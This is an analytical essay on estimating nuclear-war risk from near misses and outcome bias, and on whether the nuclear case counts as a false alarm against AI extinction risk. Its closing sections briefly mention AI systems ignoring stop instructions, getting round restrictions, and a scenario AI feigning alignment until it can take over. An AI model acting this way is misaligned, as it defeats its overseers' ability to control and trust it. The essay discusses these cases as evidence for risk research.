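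The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. The post gives several definitions. One requires that somebody broke a safety rule and somebody else took emergency action. Another requires only that participants thought the event very dangerous. Baum and colleagues use a still broader definition that includes anything that might have threatened to become a nuclear war. Their list of 60 incidents includes the B-59 incident, but also a Japanese cult's purchase of an Australian ranch where it hoped to mine uranium, and a study of nuclear options against Iraq that the American defense secretary said he had ordered out of curiosity. Giving all 60 the same chance of ending in war would produce a meaningless answer.

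Stories also change as people retell them. President Truman claimed in 1952 that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum backed by a nuclear threat, but researchers have found no evidence that he sent one. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons to the Bay of Bengal in 1971 seem to come from people misunderstanding the term "nuclear submarine", which can just mean a submarine powered by a reactor. NTI's short account of the Petrov incident mentions one American missile, but Lewis and colleagues report five, and Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was that five were too few for a real attack.

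Finally, people tend to count crises that frightened them, and fear is an unreliable guide to danger. A list built this way will leave out dangerous episodes that nobody noticed. The destroyer crews above B-59 did not know they were dropping charges on a nuclear-armed submarine, and for forty years no American list of near misses could have included the incident. The list will also contain some crises that were safer than they felt, since fear may make leaders more careful. After a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, for example, Kennedy decided not to retaliate, although he and his advisers had agreed days earlier that they would.

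## Can the alarm have been warranted if the war never came?

An estimate of how dangerous the nuclear age was does not settle whether people were right to be alarmed. That also depends on the standard we use to judge them, and people use at least three:

- the forecast came true;
- the stated probability was reasonable on the evidence of the time;
- the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) was large enough to justify the response.

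A warning can fail the first of these tests and still pass the other two, much as it can be right to refuse a lift from a drunk driver who then gets home safely.

### A precaution that usually makes no difference

Suppose a country of 200 million people faces a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, and a war would kill half of them. The chance of avoiding war for forty years is 67 percent. If the government spends $10 billion a year on better warning systems and safer weapons, it can lower the yearly risk to 0.9 percent, which raises the chance of avoiding war for forty years to just under 70 percent.

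Out of 100 possible histories, about 67 are peaceful even without the spending, 30 have a war despite it, and only about three avoid a war because of it. Each prevented war saves 100 million people, so the programme saves about 2.75 million lives on average. At a total cost of up to $400 billion, that is roughly $145,000 per life, far less than the millions of dollars per prevented death that American regulators routinely accept when they approve safety rules.

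The programme would have been well worth the money, even though a critic could truthfully say after forty years of peace that there was only a 4 percent chance it had prevented a war.

This assumes that the precautions reduce the risk by a tenth. A 1 percent yearly risk cannot justify a policy that leaves the danger unchanged or makes it worse, so a defence of what people did must show both that the danger was real and that their actions reduced it.

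### Judging decisions by their results

Many people find it hard to separate the quality of a decision from how it turned out. In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead.

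The students gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and gave the same decision −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account, seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated the successes higher.

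In another experiment, 40 people rated choices about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, using a scale from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. A man who took the $200 got 9.3 instead of 15.1 if participants learned that the gamble would have paid off.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when it succeeded.

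Some critics of the nuclear alarm may not be showing this bias. Baron and Hershey accept that, in a series of similar cases, outcomes can be fair evidence about probabilities that nobody knew beforehand. The students knew that 8 percent of patients died, but nobody knew the yearly risk of nuclear war, so the long peace is a good reason to think that many forecasters put it too high. That doesn't show that someone who put it high in 1950 was careless, because most of that peace had yet to happen.

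The same bias can make governments look wiser than they were. If a leader takes a reckless gamble in a crisis and no war follows, people who judge by results will praise the gamble.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found something similar in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* when only luck had prevented a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as well as the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one who failed.

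Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these follow-up studies, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

After ten crises that ended peacefully, a person can reasonably conclude that each was less dangerous than it looked. Doing so means revising an estimate of the danger, which the people in these experiments may not have done. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. The researchers found that people underestimate later dangers when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur,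 but tend to be more careful when they think of it as a disaster that almost happened.

### Near-certain forecasts and guarded warnings

Whether a probability was reasonable in 1950 depends on the evidence available then. Two world wars had begun in the previous fifty years. At that rate, the chance of another in the next ten years was about one in three. Counting from the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, the same two wars had begun in 135 years, which gives a chance of about one in seven. Neither figure allows for the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union or for the possibility that the bomb would make both more cautious. But they suggest that a careful person could have been very worried about the next decade without being close to certain of war.

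The main reason to doubt that war was inevitable was also available from the start. Robert Jervis, in *Or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying*, a review of Mueller's book *Atomic Obsession*, points out that the strategist Bernard Brodie believed as early as 1946 that stable mutual deterrence was possible. Other well-informed people were gloomier, including the diplomat George Kennan, who doubted that the Cold War could last long without starting a world war or undermining American society.

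So forecasters who were nearly certain of war by a fixed date were wrong about the outcome and had also claimed more than their evidence supported. Later forecasters had less excuse than people writing in 1945, because they had seen years pass without nuclear war. In 1979, after 34 such years, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, whom Mueller quotes, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. He also said that nobody could do anything to prevent it, so his warning couldn't justify any attempt at prevention.

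An exaggerated forecast can still lead to a sensible response. The precautions in the earlier example are worth taking at a yearly risk of 1 percent, so a government that overestimated the risk at 10 percent would still be right to take them. But exaggeration can also make reckless policies look sensible. A government that is sure war is coming, and expects to be weaker by then, has a reason to attack now. Jervis notes that preventive wars come from this kind of fear.

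The more guarded warnings are easier to defend. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto said that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and we can't check that against the outcome because there was no such war. The claim was reasonable if the experts of 1955 could not rule extinction out. Extinction also didn't have to be very probable to matter. Suppose the chance of war was 1 percent a year and only one such war in a hundred would have killed everyone. With about 2.8 billion people alive in 1955, that is an expected loss of 280,000 lives a year from extinction alone.

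Cautious wording doesn't prove good judgement, though. Almost nothing could refute the statement that a war "might quite possibly" kill everyone. One reader may take those words to mean a one-in-three chance, while another may take them to mean one in a thousand, and the two would accept very different sacrifices to avoid such a war.

### If the alarm helped to prevent the war

People who fear a disaster often try to prevent it. If they succeed, later generations may doubt that the fear was warranted. Prevention is therefore a second filter on the historical record. Unlike extinction, it leaves observers, but it removes the disasters that would have shown them how great the danger was.

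If the yearly risk of nuclear war was always 0.1 percent, the chance of 81 years without one was 92 percent. If the risk began at 2 percent and safeguards cut it to 0.1 percent in 1963, the chance was 65 percent. The absence of war is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under the first history as under the second, and that ratio would fall to 1.1 if the safeguards had taken effect within five years. We need some other kind of evidence to choose between these histories.

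Anybody can claim credit for preventing a disaster that didn't happen, and some precautions are in fact unnecessary. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace-safety specialists, observes that people who have never had a serious accident tend to see precautions as pointless, like snapping one's fingers to keep away elephants where there are none.

Someone who says that the alarm prevented a war has to show that fear led to a particular measure and that the measure made war less likely. Documents can often establish the first. The second is harder to prove, and the best evidence would be a crisis in which the measure visibly stopped escalation.

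The hotline between Washington and Moscow is one of the better cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". The United States had proposed improving emergency communications even before the crisis, to reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. But fear of nuclear war almost certainly produced the hotline.

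The evidence that the hotline reduced the risk is weaker. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. That may well have prevented a misunderstanding, but nobody can show that the misunderstanding would have led to war. The hotline also opened only in 1963, so it played no part in the world's survival before then, including during the Cuban crisis.

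The 1963 test ban arose partly from fear of fallout rather than fear of war. Fallout from the American test at Bikini in 1954 had caused a public outcry, and the treaty's preamble lists ending radioactive contamination among its aims. This is good evidence that public alarm can influence governments. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers went on testing and building weapons. The world's stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. The treaty certainly reduced fallout, and it may have improved relations, but there is little direct evidence that it made war less likely.

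### Mueller's case against the alarm

Mueller concedes that a "healthy appreciation" of the danger eventually led to better strategy and safety practices, but he doesn't think the peace depended on them. He argues that after two terrible wars, Soviet leaders didn't want a third and would have avoided one even if nobody had invented the bomb. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the documents of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact alliance and concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant because the Soviet side never wanted to start a major war. Kennan also wrote in 1987 that he had never believed Soviet leaders saw an invasion of Western Europe as in their interests.

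This evidence helps distinguish a risk that was always low from one that was high and then reduced, because it comes from one side's plans and not just from the absence of war. If Mastny is right, the danger of a deliberate Soviet attack was small all along.

Evidence about Soviet intentions is less useful for judging the risk of a war that nobody planned. A false alarm or a frightened submarine captain could have started one even if the Soviet Union had no wish to conquer Europe. Mastny also found that all the Warsaw Pact's scenarios assumed NATO would attack first. Officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a mistaken warning of one.

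Mueller also argues that the fear itself did great harm. The United States spent between $5 trillion and $10 trillion on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Later, fear of nuclear proliferation led to severe sanctions on Iraq and North Korea and helped win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which killed more people than the bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Saddam Hussein had shelved his weapons programmes years earlier. In the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama promised to do "everything" in his power to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and John McCain said that it must not get one "at all costs". Mueller complains that neither candidate assessed the possible consequences.

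That complaint is fair, because nobody can show that a response was justified without saying how much harm it did. In Iraq, the response was certain to do enormous harm, while the danger depended on a weapon that did not exist.

Whether the spending on the arsenal was justified is harder to judge. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, then saving a million lives is worth $10 trillion. If a war would have killed 100 million people, the arsenal would have justified that much spending by reducing the chance of war by only one percentage point over the whole Cold War. Mueller doubts that it reduced the chance at all, and some of the spending plainly created new dangers. In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs landed in a field. The bomber was on airborne alert because the United States feared a surprise Soviet attack and wanted to keep some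 bombers out of reach.

Many early alarmists would have agreed with Mueller about the arsenal. Russell and Einstein wanted governments to give up nuclear weapons, so it would be odd to blame them for the cost of building tens of thousands more. The invasion of Iraq came almost half a century after their manifesto and was a response to a different fear, of what one dictator might do with a bomb. *Atomic Obsession* treats these fears as a single obsession, and the Arms Control Association's *Dismissing Doomsday*, a largely admiring review, says the book's biggest fault is to attack one obsession with another.

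Mueller himself calls the early fears "understandable, especially at first". His case is much stronger against officials who were still basing their plans on the worst possibilities decades later, when they had a long record of peace to learn from and could have added up the cost of their precautions.

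## Can the nuclear case count as a false alarm against claims of AI risk?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill everyone. A common reply is that people once said the same about nuclear weapons. On this view, earlier warnings of doom did not come true, so the warnings about AI probably won't either.

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron treats the nuclear case as a false alarm. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years, and Miron answers that "we have heard this before". In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists led by Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", but they have not done so. Miron allows that this time could be different but would bet against it.

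Miron leaves out a condition. The committee said the bombs would destroy civilisation *if war broke out*, which in 1946 meant another world war. There hasn't been one, so nobody knows whether the committee was right.

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, adds AI to the fears he has long criticised. His older examples include H. G. Wells, who wrote just after the Second World War that the end of life was near and "cannot be evaded", and the American diplomat Joseph Grew, who was certain there would be a war with the Soviet Union. Newspapers make the same comparison more loosely. The Vindicator's *Doomsday scenarios over AI should not be taken seriously* (2026) begins with the nuclear doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the end of the world one of humanity's "oldest catch cries".

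Some people who doubt AI doom don't think the nuclear fear was false. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This comparison reassures only people who already think nuclear war is unlikely.

### A smoke detector and the toast

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds that the public first came to fear that technology would destroy civilisation just after the First World War. Since then people have feared bombing, fallout, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI. They expect each apocalypse for about twenty or thirty years, then gradually lose interest.

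Landau-Taylor thinks there is a huge audience for stories of coming disaster, whatever the facts. He also thinks these stories all make the same mistake of leaping from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon. But he says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

If Landau-Taylor is right about the audience for doom, the popularity of AI fears should count for very little, and people have to look at the reasons behind them. Their popularity would be like the alarm from a smoke detector that goes off whenever somebody makes toast. The alarm is about as likely without a fire as with one, so people learn little from it, but it isn't evidence that there is *no* fire.

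Miron's argument also depends on the failed alarms being evidence that the next one is false, and showing that requires counting them.

### How far can a count of failures go?

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find none, but humanity's survival is still ordinary evidence that the dangers were small, unless one assumes many worlds and a very narrow reference class.

If an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI starts at exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Some critics of AI alarm argue for starting at zero because humans have never gone extinct, but that was also true of every extinct species until it died out.

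The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better way to handle a run of zeroes, now known as the *rule of succession*. Suppose something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and that beforehand every possible rate seemed equally likely. The chance that it happens next time is then:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After *k* alarms and no disaster, this comes to 1 ÷ (*k* + 2). The calculation is the same as for the yearly risk of war, with the prior Beta(1, 1), so we can also work out the result for people who start with a lower estimate.

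| Failed alarms so far | Rule of succession (starts at 50%) | Starting at 10%, with Beta(1, 9) | Starting at 1%, with Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 14% | 6.7% | 0.95% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

After five false alarms, the rule gives a sixth alarm a 14 percent chance of being right, which is inside Hinton's range. After twenty, the chance for the next alarm is 4.5 percent. That is well below Hinton's range, but a 4.5 percent chance that everyone dies would still be among the worst dangers anybody faces.

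The rule favors alarmists, since it gives the first person to predict the end of the world an even chance of being right. The last column is more realistic for someone who finds such predictions far-fetched. That person starts at 1 percent and ends up only slightly lower after twenty failed alarms, so nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed before they looked at any history.

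Mueller also criticizes the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If we are still here in ten years, he says, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would be weak evidence against them, since it is only about 1.1 times as probable if AI poses no danger as it is if the risk is 10 percent.

But a long series of such claims would be testable. If twenty independent alarms each had a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty would be wrong is about 12 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it is about 82 percent. Twenty wrong alarms would therefore favour the lower figure by almost 7 to 1. This test requires independent alarms with stated probabilities, but most of the older alarms were not independent and did not come with probabilities.

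### Which warnings belong in the count?

The answer depends heavily on *k*, the number of failed alarms, and there is no agreed way to choose it. *On AI Doom* argues that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began with nuclear weapons and came in two rounds, first that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then that a superpower war would make the Earth uninhabitable. With two failed alarms, the rule of succession gives a 25 percent chance that the next alarm is correct. Adding a thousand failed religious prophecies lowers that to 0.1 percent.

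The prophecies seem out of place, because nobody who made them had studied a mechanism that could end the world. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported. He lists the Malthusian fear that population would outrun food, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He marks only the first as false, and doubts it was really a prediction of doom.

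Petillo's list gives the experts too much credit when it describes the warning of nuclear war as "true, but averted because of global cooperation". No one can show this, since a war that didn't happen may never have been likely. The evidence is much stronger for ozone. Chemists identified the gases responsible, governments restricted them, and scientists could measure the results. A warning like that shouldn't count as a false alarm just because people acted on it and limited the damage.

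The opposite mistake is to count largely correct warnings as failures. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American research institute CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. CSIS puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million over three years, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overstated the toll, but it seems wrong to call the warning a false alarm when a terrible pandemic arrived months later.

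Landau-Taylor describes a similar case. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. He correctly expected a war with destructive bombing, but he overestimated the damage. Bombers destroyed large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and about 7 percent of Europe's people died in the war, but most of the killing was done on the ground and European civilisation survived.

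Other warnings came true less dramatically. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and several colleagues warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and it harmed people for decades.

Suppose that four out of twenty serious warnings were followed by something like the disaster they described. The rule of succession gives the next warning a 23 percent chance of coming true, compared with 4.5 percent if none had been. But this is the chance of a serious disaster, and we can infer little from it about the chance of extinction. From the few cases here, a reasonable guess is that people who warn of the end of the world sometimes see a real danger and exaggerate its scale.

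In several of Miron's examples, people underestimated a technology rather than warned of harm from it. He cites the computer executive Ken Olsen, who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home, and the head of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone in 2007. Their mistakes are hardly a reason to expect little of AI.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) makes the same complaint about more recent sceptics. In a 2022 debate, Pinker doubted that larger language models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. The next model managed it, and by October 2026 an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If forecasters' records matter, sceptics' records should count too. Still, Pinker could be wrong about how capable AI becomes and right that it won't kill us, just as someone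 in 1945 could have underestimated the hydrogen bomb and correctly expected peace.

Each side can easily find past examples that support it. A single fear that didn't come true proves almost nothing, because everyone already knew that some fears don't, and anyone looking for one was bound to find it. It would mean more if it had been drawn at random from all the serious warnings of the past. A forum user called marcel2 asked several people in AI safety whether a list of such warnings existed, and found none. He suggested recording, among other things, whether several people who worked on the technology had thought it dangerous. Researchers would also have to choose their criteria before looking at how each case turned out. Until somebody compiles a list this way, any stated "base rate" of false alarms depends on a guess about which examples to count.

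### A case that is still open

Suppose a doctor warns a twenty-year-old smoker about lung cancer, and the smoker is still healthy at forty. The warning was not a false alarm. The twenty healthy years are some evidence that this smoker's risk is lower than average, but the smoker still smokes and could still get lung cancer.

Nuclear forecasts with a date, such as Bertrand Russell's prediction for the end of the twentieth century, have failed and count as false alarms. The claim that nuclear weapons could one day destroy civilisation has no date, and governments still have more than 12,000 warheads, so it is too early to call that claim a false alarm.

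Landau-Taylor also describes how popular fear moved from the blast of the bombs to radioactive fallout and then to nuclear winter. These can't be counted as three false alarms, because all three were about what a war would do, and no war has tested them. He has other reasons for doubting them, such as how quickly smoke from Canadian wildfires left the upper atmosphere in 2017. Those are arguments about physics, and their strength doesn't depend on whether peace has lasted.

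The same distinction applies to AI. One version of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, ends with an AI exterminating humanity in 2030. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches human abilities in general, though its members' median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. If no such system exists by the late 2030s, they will have been wrong about the timing, but that would not show that such a system would be safe.

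Including the nuclear case matters less than either side might expect, because it changes the rule's estimate only slightly whether the list of other failed alarms is short or long. With four others, it lowers the estimate from 17 to 14 percent, and with nineteen, from 4.8 to 4.5 percent.

### Is humanity good at handling dangerous technology?

Perhaps no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 because people are good at managing dangerous inventions, in which case they may manage AI too. People who work on existential risk have argued about this for years, with some attributing the long peace to competence and others citing the near misses as evidence of luck.

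One worked example from that debate compares two hypotheses. If humanity is competent, there is a 70 percent chance that everyone survives, a 20 percent chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10 percent chance that nobody does. If humanity is incompetent, those chances are 10, 20 and 70 percent. Everyone surviving is seven times as likely if humanity is competent, so a person who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should, on finding that everyone survived, become 87.5 percent confident that humanity is competent.

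That falls to 52 percent for someone who imagines many worlds and treats themselves as a random pick from the people now alive in them. But it falls mainly because the example assumes that disasters kill nearly everyone. No man-made disaster since 1945 has killed even a tenth of the world's people, which is good evidence, on either way of counting, that people have been competent or that the danger was small.

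We can't tell from the record which of those two explanations is right. If Soviet and American leaders never wanted a war, as Mueller believes, they didn't need much skill to avoid one. Oddly, he also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint kept the peace, the nuclear case suggests that restraining AI could work, but it doesn't show that restraint is unnecessary.

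Even if governments avoided nuclear war through skill, that skill may not carry over to AI. They learned to keep weapons they hoped never to use, whereas companies and governments want to use AI as widely as they can. They want to avoid losing control of it, and the closest nuclear comparison to that is accidents and false warnings, where the record is mixed. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but at Goldsboro a single switch may have been all that prevented one.

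### Different dangers, different safeguards

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. American law calls for keeping a human involved in those decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. In the scenarios that worry many AI researchers, by contrast, an AI kills people in pursuit of its own goal, without any human deciding to kill anyone.

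| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to go wrong | A leader orders an attack, or a mistake leads to one | Someone misuses a system, or it acts against its operators' wishes |
| What holds the danger back | Fear of retaliation, few owners, scarce materials | Testing, monitoring, regulation, customers who want reliable products |
| How the technology is used | It mostly sits in storage | Many people use it every day |
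| How fast it changes | Slowly since the 1960s | A great deal from year to year |

Some of these differences make AI look safer than nuclear weapons. Developers can test an AI system before releasing it and withdraw it if it misbehaves, and no rival's AI is ready to destroy a city within half an hour. But software is far easier to copy than a warhead, and fear of retaliation, which may have been the main thing preventing nuclear war, would not obviously deter a machine.

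AI may also do its damage more slowly than a nuclear attack would. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC research centre, criticises comparisons between AI and a sudden nuclear attack, warning that they encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Its subtitle suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. If AI does its damage gradually, people will have more time to respond, but there may never be an obvious moment to do so.

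The 81 years without nuclear war are weak evidence about AI, because whatever kept nuclear weapons unused mostly doesn't apply to AI, and AI has safeguards that nuclear weapons lack. These differences don't show which technology is more dangerous.

### What smaller AI failures can tell us

AI itself is a better source of evidence. Smaller AI failures, like smaller nuclear events, would leave nearly everybody alive to notice them. No such nuclear events have happened since 1945, but people have already reported AI failures. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls talk of human extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy, but also says that AI is already causing harm.

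These failures are evidence about larger ones to the extent that they share causes. We learn little about whether a future system could escape human control when a system gives a customer a wrong answer. We learn more when a system ignores an instruction to stop, or gets round a restriction its developers thought secure, because this shows that one step towards a larger failure can happen.

How much more depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse, which nobody knows. Suppose a thousand AI failures a year each do a million dollars of damage. If failures ten times as costly are ten times as rare, we should expect a trillion-dollar failure about once in a thousand years. If they are only three times as rare, we should expect more than one a year. A long list of small failures fits either pattern. Small failures can also make large ones less likely, if engineers find and fix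 their causes.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Most people who fear AI and most who don't would therefore have expected the world to survive those systems, so its survival favors neither side. It is evidence only against people who predicted a disaster by now. Having survived the systems built so far is also little comfort if later ones are more dangerous.

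An AI's good behaviour could also mislead. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the AI bides its time until "it looks like alignment was solved", meaning that its goals seem to match what people want. A system like that would behave well for as long as it was weak, but so would a safe one, so good behaviour would not show which kind it was. Sceptics can fairly object that this kind of fear is hard to refute by waiting. To test it, researchers would have to look for signs that distinguish the two kinds of system, such as whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think that nobody is watching.
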